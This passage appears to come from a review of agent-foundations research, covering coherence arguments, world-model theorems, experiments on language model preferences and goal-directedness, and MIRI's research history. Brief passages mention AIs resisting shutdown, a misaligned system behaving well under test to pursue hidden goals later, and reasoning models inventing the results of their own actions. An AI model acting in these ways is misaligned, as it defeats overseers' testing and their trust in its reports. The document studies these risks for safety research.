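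Wyeth compares agency to biological life. Evolution produced every living thing, most carry their genes in DNA, and thermodynamics limits them all, yet an oak and a bacterium work in very different ways. If agency is like that, there are general principles to learn but no short theory that explains every agent. Researchers who want safety should then choose particular confusions that matter for it, such as what it would mean for people to be able to read what a learning system knows, or for one system to reliably let another correct it.

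A commenter, evidently Richard Ngo, replied that Wyeth had misunderstood the phrase. People who use it mean that the current theory of agency, expected utility maximization, has anomalies and limitations that point to a much better theory, not that no theory exists. The commenter compared them to physicists before Einstein who said they were confused about space and time. It would have been a mistake to tell those physicists that their equations already made accurate predictions, or that they should work only on confusions relevant to some practical problem.

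Wyeth thinks expected utility maximization works well for ideal agents but doesn't expect an equally tidy theory for agents with limited computing power. Anomalies show that a theory is incomplete, but several separate theories might fill the gaps. Another commenter argued that a theory of limited agents should reduce to the theory of ideal ones as the limits are removed, much as relativity gives Newton's results at low speeds. Wyeth answered that this is a condition such a theory would have to meet, not evidence that one exists. That seems right, though both sides relied mostly on general expectations about how science develops.

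Tsvi Benson-Tilsen objected that one could have said the same of biology before Darwin, which also had an extensive literature and, after Linnaeus, a scheme for classifying every species. Wyeth replied that biologists then had no good answer to central questions such as where species come from, and suspected that the understanding of agency today is more formal and unified than biology was in 1800. Benson-Tilsen then changed the example to 1900, when biologists had the theory of evolution but knew nothing of gene regulatory networks, in which genes switch one another on and off. They lacked a fundamental concept and couldn't have said which one. The example shows that a field with a large literature can still be missing something important. But the same argument applies to any field at any time, so it gives no particular reason to expect a missing theory of agency.

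Wyeth claimed that a person could combine existing work into an account that explains agency about as well as evolution and genetics explain life. Benson-Tilsen called that a low bar, and they agreed that such an account would not be enough for alignment. But they disagreed about what to study next. Wyeth would work directly on questions such as what it means to trust an AI system. Benson-Tilsen thinks that a mind able to change itself may discard the parts researchers have studied, so researchers have to understand minds in general to know which parts will last.

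Wyeth also pointed out that people can write programs they can verify, even though they can't verify an arbitrary program. Similarly, they might design one predictable agent without understanding all agents. This is a good argument for a narrower theory, but it assumes that people design the agent. Judging a trained network is more like verifying a program that somebody else wrote.

Altair's comparison with computer science works only if agency also has one good definition. The long reply to *Agent foundations* suggested that computation may have been a lucky case. Turing and Church defined computation in quite different ways, but their definitions turned out to cover exactly the same calculations, as did several later ones. That agreement is strong evidence that the mathematicians had found something real. Definitions of agency haven't converged like this. A reader commenting on *Agency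 is not a natural kind* noted that there are many concepts of agency besides utility maximization, such as active inference, which describes agents as acting to make their predictions come true. The reader still thought agency could be as legitimate a scientific concept as many in biology, which need not have sharp boundaries.

In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one participant listed about 20 candidates and asked which were agents. The reply counted a nematode worm, Amazon and a version of Claude as agents, left out evolution by natural selection, and said it was only sometimes useful to think of the United Kingdom as one. It described agents as an "empirical cluster" with no natural sharp definition. A theory of agency could still cover the clear cases, but it would resemble theories in biology more than the theory of computation.

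### Money pumps

The most common argument that advanced agents will all be alike in one important way is based on what happens to agents with inconsistent preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each strongly enough to pay a dollar for the option it prefers. It starts with A and 300 dollars.

| Trade | Agent now holds | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| A and $1 for C | C | $299 |
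| C and $1 for B | B | $298 |
| B and $1 for A | A | $297 |

The agent liked every trade, but it now has what it started with and three dollars less. After 100 rounds it has no money. Philosophers call this a money pump. No set of scores can describe such preferences, just as none can describe majority votes that form a cycle.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences fit expected utility maximization exactly when they meet four conditions. *Completeness* means that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* rules out circles like the one above. *Independence* means that if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z with the same odds. *Continuity* means, roughly, that a small enough change in the probabilities never reverses a strict preference.

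Many people in AI safety have argued from such results that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility can be exploited, that a sufficiently advanced AI won't let itself be exploited, and that it will therefore act as an expected utility maximizer. They often add that such a maximizer will seek resources and resist being shut down. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the cited theorems and found that none supports the first claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, isn't about exploitation. Money-pump arguments are, but they need further assumptions.

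Thornley's main counterexample is an agent with incomplete preferences, such as someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, but even with the dollar they still can't rank the two. They might trade the egg and a dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer with nothing gained.

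However, they can avoid the loss by never taking anything worse than an option they have already turned down. If they have turned down the egg with a dollar, they keep the album when someone offers the egg alone. Thornley shows that if an agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades, following this rule never makes it act against a preference. Such an agent is safe from money pumps of this sort, yet no utility function describes it. This matters for alignment because it leaves open whether developers could build a very capable AI that isn't a utility maximizer.

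A reader of *There are no coherence theorems* objected that the same reasoning could be used to deny that there are impossibility theorems about voting, since Kenneth Arrow's theorem also rests on assumptions that may not hold. Thornley replied that the title used other people's definition of a coherence theorem, under which the theorem must prove that an agent either maximizes expected utility or risks exploitation. The objection has some merit as a criticism of the title, but it doesn't affect the example of the egg and the album.

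There is also a worry that expected utility maximization describes everything and so predicts nothing. Whatever a system does, we can write down a utility function that it maximizes. If $h^*$ is the complete history of its behaviour, let

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h = h^*, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A robot that twitches forever maximizes this function perfectly. One of Wyeth's readers asked whether anyone could rule out on theoretical grounds that physics itself is an agent, since physicists describe moving objects as following paths that minimize a quantity called the action.

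Grace (2021) answered that a theory can allow every behaviour and still make some behaviours much more likely than others. She also noted that coherence is a relation between what an agent does and its internal preferences and beliefs, so an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can invent a consistent story about its behaviour. Nor can we tell whether someone is being exploited through a cycle of trades until we know what they care about. A tourist who buys tickets from Paris to Rome, Madrid and back to Paris has spent money to end up where they started, but nobody has exploited them if they wanted the trip.

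AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes coherence as a pressure on agents that have preferences, though the pressure may be too weak to matter in a given case. Under the money pump argument, a system has a reason to remove circular preferences if it has preferences about outcomes, meets people who exploit the circular ones, and can learn from its losses. The argument can't show that a language model is such a system.

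### What a capable agent must know

Unlike an expected utility maximizer, a trained network doesn't have separate parts for its knowledge and its goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of tasks, its choices must still reveal a model of its surroundings. This model is an estimate of the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that the world will go from state *s* to state *s′* if the agent takes action *a*.

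The theorem applies to worlds with finitely many states, in which the agent can see everything and get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals of up to *n* steps in sequence, which may let it choose between alternatives. Its chance of reaching each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof gives a method for extracting the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. We ask the agent to bring about one of two results over 100 pulls, and to commit itself with its first action: either the door opens at most *k* times, or it opens more often than that. A competent agent commits itself to the likelier result. If it switches from one to the other when *k* is around 70, the probability is about 0.7. Repeating this for every state and action gives the whole model, without looking inside the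 agent. The error is at most

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1 - P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

An agent that reliably achieves goals with many steps must have an accurate model of its world. For an event with probability 0.5, an agent that succeeds at least 90% as often as possible (δ = 0.1) on goals with 101 steps gives an estimate within about 0.075 of the true probability. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as possible still gives an estimate within 0.023 if the goals have 10,001 steps.

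The theorem has two gaps that matter for safety. If an event has a probability of one in a thousand, the first agent's error could be nearly five times that, so the agent need not know about rare events, and catastrophes are usually rare. The theorem also does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's choices may reveal nothing about how the world works, even if it performs its task perfectly.

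To test the method, they trained agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't strictly apply to any of them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as one over the square root of the length of the goals the agents could handle, as the theorem predicts. This is encouraging, but the world was tiny and the agents were not language models. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything or that act partly at random, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to compute a model.

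Earlier conceptual work helped with this result, though much of it came from outside alignment. AI researchers had long disputed whether intelligent behaviour needs a model of the world. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it doesn't, because a machine can consult the world directly. The definitions of states, actions and goals come from reinforcement learning and logic. Leonard Savage had shown that one can attribute beliefs and a utility function to any agent with suitably consistent preferences, but those beliefs need not be true. The "good regulator theorem" of 1970 seemed to prove that anything that controls a system must model it, but under its definition even a controller that does the same thing in every situation is a model. Richens and colleagues cite Wentworth's 2021 discussion of this flaw. So work in agent foundations had helped clarify what a better theorem would have to prove.

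The theorem has not cleared up the term "world model" for everyone. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) reports that people still apply the term to systems as different as video generators, learned simulators and programs that predict actions and observations together. The theorem covers only one of these meanings. It also doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan, or what the agent is trying to achieve.

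### Whether language models have coherent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for the other half of a utility maximizer, the values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two they preferred. They then tried to find numbers that would explain the answers. Since a model doesn't always give the same answer, they gave each outcome an average utility *m* and a variance *v*. To predict a choice between outcomes 1 and 2, they divided the gap between the averages by the combined spread:

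$$z = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}}.$$

The model should choose outcome 1 as often as a draw from a standard bell curve falls below *z*. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84 percent of the time.

The numbers fitted larger models better. The probability that a model's preferences among three outcomes formed a circle, like the one in the money pump, fell below 1 percent in the largest models, compared with 25 percent for a model that chose at random. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value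 systems had emerged in these models.

Later experiments make this conclusion look too strong. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed list of choices, and that a better test is whether it also fits new ones. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They made seven versions, from worst to best, of each of 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes and checked whether a model chose it at least as often as the version just below it.

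The standard version of GPT-5.4 passed this test in 41 percent of the 3,000 comparisons, or 59 percent when it could reason before answering. The smaller Mini version did better, at 54 and 74 percent, so coherence did not simply increase with size. The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. Some failures may be gaps in a model's preferences rather than contradictions. A model that can't rank A against B, like the person with the egg and the album, might choose arbitrarily and not respond to a small improvement. Ajayi and colleagues' method of improving one option comes from earlier philosophy, and Thornley uses it to tell a gap from indifference.

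Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, studied circular preferences. Suppose a model picks A over B 60 percent of the time and B over C 70 percent. If it has a single ranking with some random noise, it should pick A over C at least 70 percent of the time. They tested seven open-weight models and found more violations of this rule than noise could explain. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, one model would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

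A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the answers better than one ranking did. Such a mixture inside one model can produce circles in the same way that a group's majority preferences can form a circle even when each person's ranking is consistent. Chawla and colleagues suggest that training on text by millions of people with different values could produce this mixture. But they also found circles in answers to factual questions, such as which of two American cities has more people. A model can't have conflicting values about that, so some of the circles may come from inconsistent guessing. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment in which models were asked how much a person would pay for things. If the answers are 50 dollars for one item and 30 for another, then 20 dollars should make up for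 swapping the first for the second. The models' answers did not fit any single utility function, though they were judgements about other people's preferences, not the models' own.

The most serious problem for the idea that these preferences are goals comes from *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), which also confirmed that the preferences exist. Zhou and Ackerman repeated the choice experiment with seven models, and their fitted utilities correctly predicted 94 percent of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition. If the models wanted the outcomes they had chosen, they should write better when one of those outcomes was at stake.

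The models did not do better work when promised an outcome they preferred. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the work done for a favourite outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. When the models were asked directly to make an effort, judges preferred the result 77 percent of the time, so the models could have done better. Their work also got worse when the sponsor's cause was plainly harmful, so what the sponsor would fund had at least some effect. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or their preferences may affect other behaviour. Still, this is good evidence that a model can rank outcomes fairly consistently without working to bring about the ones it ranks highly.

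All these studies relied on utility theory for the definition of a coherent preference and the tests for it. That theory came from economics and psychology long before deconfusion. AI safety's coherence arguments did help make the question interesting to ask about language models. And Zhou and Ackerman could not have designed their experiment without the distinction between having a ranking and pursuing a goal.

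### Measuring goal-directedness

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure how hard a model pursues a goal that somebody gives it. They noticed that earlier research on AI often equated goal-directedness with success, including a literature review that Adam Shimi wrote with two colleagues in 2021. But a system may fail because it lacks a skill or because it doesn't use a skill it has. Only the latter shows a lack of goal-directedness. They therefore defined it as

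$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]},$$

where *R* is the score on a task and "full use" means the best score the model could get with the skills it has. A score of 1 means that the model used all of its relevant ability, and 0 means that it did no better than by acting at random.

Everitt and colleagues gave a model the task of building the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model could measure each block repeatedly, with a typical error of 10 percent per measurement. For an 8-centimetre block, that error is 0.8 centimetres, and averaging 16 measurements reduces it to 0.2. They first tested how accurately the model could estimate the height of a single block, then used the result to simulate how tall a tower it should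 be able to build. Goal-directedness is the model's actual improvement over choosing blocks at random, divided by the improvement in the simulation. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, so if the simulated tower is 17 centimetres and the model's is 16.4, its goal-directedness is 1.4 ÷ 2, or 0.7.

None of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tested in the spring of 2025 was clearly fully goal-directed on this task. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger job than when it was the only job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order across different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a property of the model rather than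 of one particular task.

These models are now old. Everitt and colleagues couldn't systematically test the newer kind, which reason at length before acting, because they often made up the results of their own actions. The results are more useful as evidence that the measure works than as a description of current AI. The measure also covers only goals stated in the prompt, while people who worry about misaligned AI are mainly concerned with goals that a system acquired in training and nobody gave it.

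This study more clearly needed conceptual work than the others did. Everitt and colleagues couldn't have measured goal-directedness separately from success without first distinguishing the two. Much of the work they built on came from philosophers and alignment researchers who had tried to define goals and agents. Rohin Shah, a critic of MIRI's theories, was a co-author. But the distinction was modest, and they made it while designing an experiment, without needing a finished general theory of agency first.

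Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, find its way through text mazes to a target square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the target every time. The model was also drawn to keys that didn't help it reach the target. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. In another maze with two equally short routes, it collected an unnecessary key about two thirds of the time.

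They also trained simple programs called probes to read information from the network's internal activity. Before the model reasoned about its move, the probes could recover a rough map with its own position and the target, along with some of its planned steps. Afterward, they recovered less of the map and more about the next move. The model's actions mostly agreed with the map, including when the map was wrong. Researchers can then ask whether a bad move came from a false belief about the maze or from pursuing something else, which they can't always tell from the move alone.

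Arghal and colleagues had another reason to look inside the model. A system with the wrong goals might behave well during a test because that helps it achieve those goals later. They cite *Risks from Learned Optimization*, in which theorists described this problem with behavioural tests in 2019, well before experimenters had maze-navigating language models to study.

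## What did MIRI's own deconfusion programmes produce?

Most of the evidence on how much confusion MIRI resolved comes from the institute itself, which listed its successes, graded its yearly progress against predictions, and eventually announced that its largest project had failed.

### The successes claimed in 2018

Nate Soares gave MIRI's "history of success" as one reason to expect more progress, though he noted that this was his own judgement. His list begins with two beliefs that MIRI had helped to establish: that accidents with advanced AI are an important risk, and that an aligned AI is at least possible in theory. The second relies partly on the argument that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he could foresee the killings and wouldn't want them. An agent that cares about consequences has the same kind of reason to keep its present goals,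 so a good goal might survive even if an AI can rewrite itself.

The list also includes problems MIRI stated early, such as corrigibility (getting an AI system to accept correction) and subsystem alignment (keeping the parts of a system from working against the whole). The mathematical results include logical induction, new decision theories, and reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that let agents reason about one another without an endless regress.

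Another of the problems, the "Löbian obstacle", concerns an agent that acts only when it can prove that an action is safe. Suppose it is considering whether to build a successor that reasons by the same rules. It would like to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Let *T* be the agent's system of proof, let ⊢ mean "proves", and let □*P* mean "*P* is provable in *T*". Löb's theorem says that for any statement *P*,

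$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \vdash P.$$

If an agent could prove that its own rules are reliable about every statement, it could prove every statement, including false ones. So a consistent agent can't prove that a successor using the same rules is reliable about every statement.

One of the smaller results on the list also uses Löb's theorem. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other will. Let *P* be "both cooperate". If *P* is provable, each program can prove that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. This establishes □*P* → *P*, and by Löb's theorem *P* is provable. The programs therefore cooperate, even though each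 one's decision depends on the other's.

Anyone with the training can check these results, but they describe idealized reasoners with unlimited time to search for proofs. Soares also counted a well-stated problem as an achievement. That is reasonable if the goal is deconfusion, but it means his list of achievements could grow for years without anyone solving the problems on it.

### Predictions and grades

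Soares also predicted each year how much progress MIRI would make in each research area, and later graded the results. The scale ran from 1 for "limited" progress through 3 for "modest" to 5 for "sizable". MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) explains that the score depended on the largest single result, so ten modest results in a year still counted as modest progress. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) gives three years of predictions and grades, shown here with the prediction first:

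| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 |
| Error tolerance | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
| Value specification | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 |

Naturalized induction is about how an agent can learn about a world that contains it. Vingean reflection is about how to trust an agent smarter than oneself, whose actions one can't predict in detail. Error tolerance means keeping a system safe when its designers have made mistakes, and value specification means giving it the right goals.

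Eight of the 15 predictions were exactly right. Progress exceeded the prediction four times and fell short three times. This is a respectable record, but all three shortfalls were in error tolerance and value specification, arguably the two areas closest to making an actual system safe. Neither scored above 2, and together they averaged 1.3, compared with 3.6 for the other three areas. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) acknowledges that MIRI had planned to put more effort into both areas that year and made relatively little progress on them.

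When Scott Garrabrant took over MIRI's predictions in 2018, he reorganized the categories and put most of the work on Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value specification under one heading. For 2016, that heading showed a prediction of 3 and a grade of 4. MIRI warned readers that the closeness of the two figures hid several failed predictions, because unexpected success in one area had cancelled out disappointment in the others.

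Garrabrant's predictions for 2018 were too optimistic in three of five categories. In its review of that year, MIRI gave decision theory a 2 where he had predicted a 3, work on how agents model the world a 1 where he had predicted a 3, and work on trusting other agents a 1 where he had predicted a 2. The other two categories scored 2, as predicted. But the grades covered only published work, and MIRI had kept more of its research private than Garrabrant expected. MIRI described the published results as interesting but not groundbreaking, and said they were a poor guide to its overall progress. It then stopped making these predictions because it couldn't tell how much of its 2019 work would be public.

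Another weakness of the grades is that MIRI awarded them to itself. A 5 for the year of logical induction shows how impressive its researchers found the theorem, not how much less confused anyone was about AI. Outsiders also struggled to assess the work. Open Philanthropy had several technical advisers review five of MIRI's best results from 2015 and 2016, and still found the work "especially difficult to evaluate". It gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), written for donors and much more sympathetic, also found the quality hard to judge independently, because the work was so abstract and seldom had a local application.

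### The directions begun in 2017

By then, MIRI had moved much of its effort into a different programme, based on ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein. Soares described three themes. The most ambitious was to find new foundations for optimization that people could understand and aim from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. Another was to find parts of thinking that could be transparent, without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI. The third was to test some of the deeper alignment problems in software.

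The new work was still supposed to be deconfusion. The researchers wrote programs, mostly in Haskell, to test their intuitions, and Soares said the new algorithms wouldn't be sorting pictures of cats any time soon. He was excited that engineers could now contribute. Earlier work had needed a rare type of mathematician, so MIRI couldn't speed it up much by hiring. He admitted that the case for the new work relied mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what it made possible.

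MIRI grew quickly to pursue deconfusion research. Its yearly spending rose from about $2.1 million in 2017 to just over $7.4 million in 2020, though the 2020 figure included the cost of moving staff during the pandemic. MIRI (2019) expected to have a research team of 20 by February 2020.

Most of the results stayed inside the institute under a policy that MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default". Soares worried that an insight might help people build more powerful AI, but he also gave several reasons related to how researchers think. Some had noticed themselves flinching from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet considered. People reported thinking more freely at MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private. Privacy also saved researchers the time needed to explain half-formed ideas. Soares compared these ideas to Faraday's notebooks, which most scientists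 could safely ignore until Maxwell had turned them into a few equations.

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. Researchers elsewhere wouldn't be able to build on the work or point out mistakes, MIRI would find it harder to recruit, and donors would have less to judge it by. He still predicted that the policy would speed up research considerably overall.

### From steady progress to failure

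In December 2019, Soares reported that progress had been disappointingly slower than he expected, but he described "steadily feeling less confused each week than the week before". He and his colleagues would stare at a difficulty for hours, realize they had been thinking about it wrongly, and come away understanding it better. Sometimes three problems that looked unrelated turned out to need the same branch of mathematics. He expected exciting results "reasonably soon".

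A year later, MIRI (2020) published Soares's statement that the attempt to find new foundations had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep making it their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. They stopped partly because they thought AGI might arrive before research at this pace could help. Soares and others still had some hope for the theory, and some staff tried to rescue the project while others left.

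These two statements pose a problem for Soares's 2018 argument that MIRI should judge its work by how much confusion it removed. By that measure, 2019 was a good year, but he gave up on the project just afterwards. The researchers may really have become less confused, but about matters that didn't bring them closer to a workable foundation, or they may have been mistaken in thinking they were less confused. Outsiders can't tell which, because the researchers didn't publish the frameworks.

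Some of MIRI's other work did become public. In 2020, MIRI singled out Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", which treat the boundary between an agent and its surroundings as one of several ways to divide up a situation. The usual models assume that this boundary is fixed. MIRI also praised "infra-Bayesianism", developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, which describes how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one is considering. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner can only shift its confidence among those hypotheses, even if all of them are false.

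### Towards policy and communication

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans while supporting its older research on a smaller scale. In the 2024 strategy update, chief executive Malo Bourgon said the institute would now put policy and communication ahead of research. Its leaders had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected, and in a poll in autumn 2023, half of the MIRI researchers who answered expected AGI within nine years. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings about AI more seriously than MIRI's leaders had predicted. One staff member disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best and that it should do more experiments and develop theory for safety standards.

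The agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) praised its work but said that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in the time available. Abram Demski, who lost his job, continued much the same research independently. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024), he wrote that confusion about concepts such as human values was still the bottleneck in AI safety. He therefore shared MIRI's view of the problem but, unlike MIRI, thought it was still worth working on.

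That December, MIRI said that alignment research, both its own and others', had gone "far too slowly" to prevent disaster. A year later, in a personal comment on MIRI's fundraiser, an employee called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" for its time, because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee thought a later research push, in 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. MIRI has kept to its new course. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), a June newsletter, covers graphics for readers to share and six papers for a workshop on technical AI governance.

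### The team of 2022–23

The only detailed inside account of MIRI's attempts at deconfusion after 2020 comes from a small team that Soares mentored between September 2022 and September 2023. Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Thomas Kwa started the team, and Jeremy Gillen and two others joined later. They met Soares for about four hours a day in one week out of six. The team members explain in the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues that they set out to study the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities may carry over to new situations where its alignment doesn't. They ended up studying idealized goal-directed thinking in general.

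Kwa described the method as finding two intuitions in tension, one that something is possible and one that it isn't, then working through concrete cases and trying to prove theorems until the tension goes away. He thought some of MIRI's decision theory might have begun this way, with Newcomb's problem. In this puzzle, a very reliable predictor puts $1,000 in an open box. It also puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box. If it expects you to take both, it leaves the closed box empty. The contents are already fixed when you choose, so taking both always gets you $1,000 more than taking only the closed box. Yet people who take both usually leave with $1,000, while people who take only the closed box usually leave with $1 million. Kwa said theorists resolved the tension by deciding that doing well matters more than following principles that people had assumed were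 rational. Many philosophers still prefer to take both boxes, so others may not feel that this removes the confusion.

The second half of the method seemed to Kwa much like ordinary research, but he never learned to do the first half. As an exercise, the team considered a driver who passes a cliff and feels able to swerve off it, although a deterministic universe seems to rule that out. Kwa saw only an ambiguity in the word "could". He found the intuitions that other members shared either silly or impossible to understand.

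The best example of the method is Gillen's attempt to design, on paper, a very simple agent that could improve its beliefs without changing what its goal meant. In some idealized models of learning, each hypothesis is a complete and separate description of the world, so a goal stated in terms of one may mean nothing in another. Gillen tried a Bayes net, which represents the world as variables linked by probabilities. An agent can replace part of the net with something more detailed and leave the rest alone. For example, an agent that wants a warm room could learn a better theory of how its heater works without changing what "room temperature" means.

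Barnett noticed that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. To see why that is difficult, suppose it can read a thermometer before deciding what to do. In standard decision theory, the reading *e* is worth

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, e] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a],$$

where *U* is how well things turn out and *a* is the action. If the room is equally likely to be warm or cold, and the right heater setting is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the agent expects 0.5 without looking and 1 after looking, so the reading is worth 0.5. But the first "max" is a choice that the agent will make later, when it knows more. To calculate the value of looking, it has to predict its own future planning. In a complicated world it can't do that in detail without doing all the planning now.

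Several attempts to repair the design led to the same difficulty, which MIRI had already studied in its work on Vingean reflection and logical induction. Gillen came to respect that work more, but said the exercise produced nothing new to other people. That the team ran into the same difficulty is some evidence that the older problems are real obstacles, not just products of how MIRI first posed them. The evidence would be stronger if the team had come from outside MIRI's tradition.

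The members judged the year differently. Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" by the results. He thought the project had generated too few concrete problems and had no clear way to affect the world, so members seldom found out whether they were making progress. But he had learned to think more concretely about how minds work. Gillen called the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment, but also reported learning more in those months than in any other period of life. Gillen found it odd to complain that nobody supplied concrete problems, because a large part of what members were there to learn was how to turn vague confusion into such problems.

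Barnett was disappointed by the lack of progress but could now see why various alignment proposals would fail, and could recognize confusion in his thinking from a year earlier. Hebbar was still pursuing an idea from June 2023 that he found concrete enough to work on. He added that one person can have a good enough sense of an informal problem to work on it without being able to convey that sense to anyone else. This is a problem for Soares's defence of deconfusion, which relied heavily on people being able to share the result.

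### Why the programmes failed

The team's inexperience hurt it. Kwa said that nobody except Barnett, who had a master's degree in physics, had more than a year and a half of research experience. But inexperience can't explain the larger failure of 2020, because MIRI's most senior researchers led that project.

The team's year wasn't a good test of the method either. Barnett thought the team didn't understand what Soares wanted until around June 2023, after losing months on work Soares didn't consider promising. Gillen estimated that poor communication made the project take about twice as long. Soares replied that he had never offered to be a full-time mentor. Hebbar had asked him for help, and he had reluctantly agreed to help occasionally. Soares also said that if he had seen a way to solve alignment by experimenting on a small language model, he would have been doing it himself.

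Secrecy affected both projects. Soares withheld many of his ideas from the team because he thought they might help people build more powerful AI. The members also found it hard to tell which of their own ideas derived from his, which discouraged them from sharing anything. They eventually talked to Buck Shlegeris, who had worked at MIRI, and Kwa said he would have left sooner if he had heard Shlegeris's objections earlier. The main objection was that the team's ideas weren't different enough from other computer scientists' ideas to make easy discoveries likely. This suggests that secrecy kept the project going after an outsider could have seen its faults, though secrecy may not have caused those faults. Gillen thought the secrecy rules were basically reasonable, and Kwa wasn't sure that full access to Soares's ideas would have helped.

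Demski had the impression that secrecy slowed research significantly because it removed feedback. He also never understood what was supposed to happen if MIRI privately discovered something good enough. MIRI produced logical induction while it was publishing most of its work, but it later changed its subject, staff and methods as well as its publication policy, so comparing the two periods can't show how much secrecy mattered. The comparison still gives little support to Soares's prediction of a considerable speed-up.

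The difficulty of the subject could explain any of these failures, so this explanation is hard to test, but some separate evidence supports it. Kwa said that an approach has to be both tractable and relevant, and that the team kept abandoning ideas because they were only one of the two. MIRI's grades from 2015 to 2017 show a similar pattern, with good progress on logic and much less on correcting an AI system or giving it the right goals. More experienced researchers, who published their work, had run into the same trouble.

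The record doesn't show whether the programmes fell short because the problem was difficult or because the theory behind them was flawed. Soares couldn't tell in 2020 either, although he knew everything the researchers had tried. His statement gave no technical details of the foundations they had tried to build, so another group trying again would have to find out for itself which ideas didn't work.

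## Which clarifications were used by people who train and test models?

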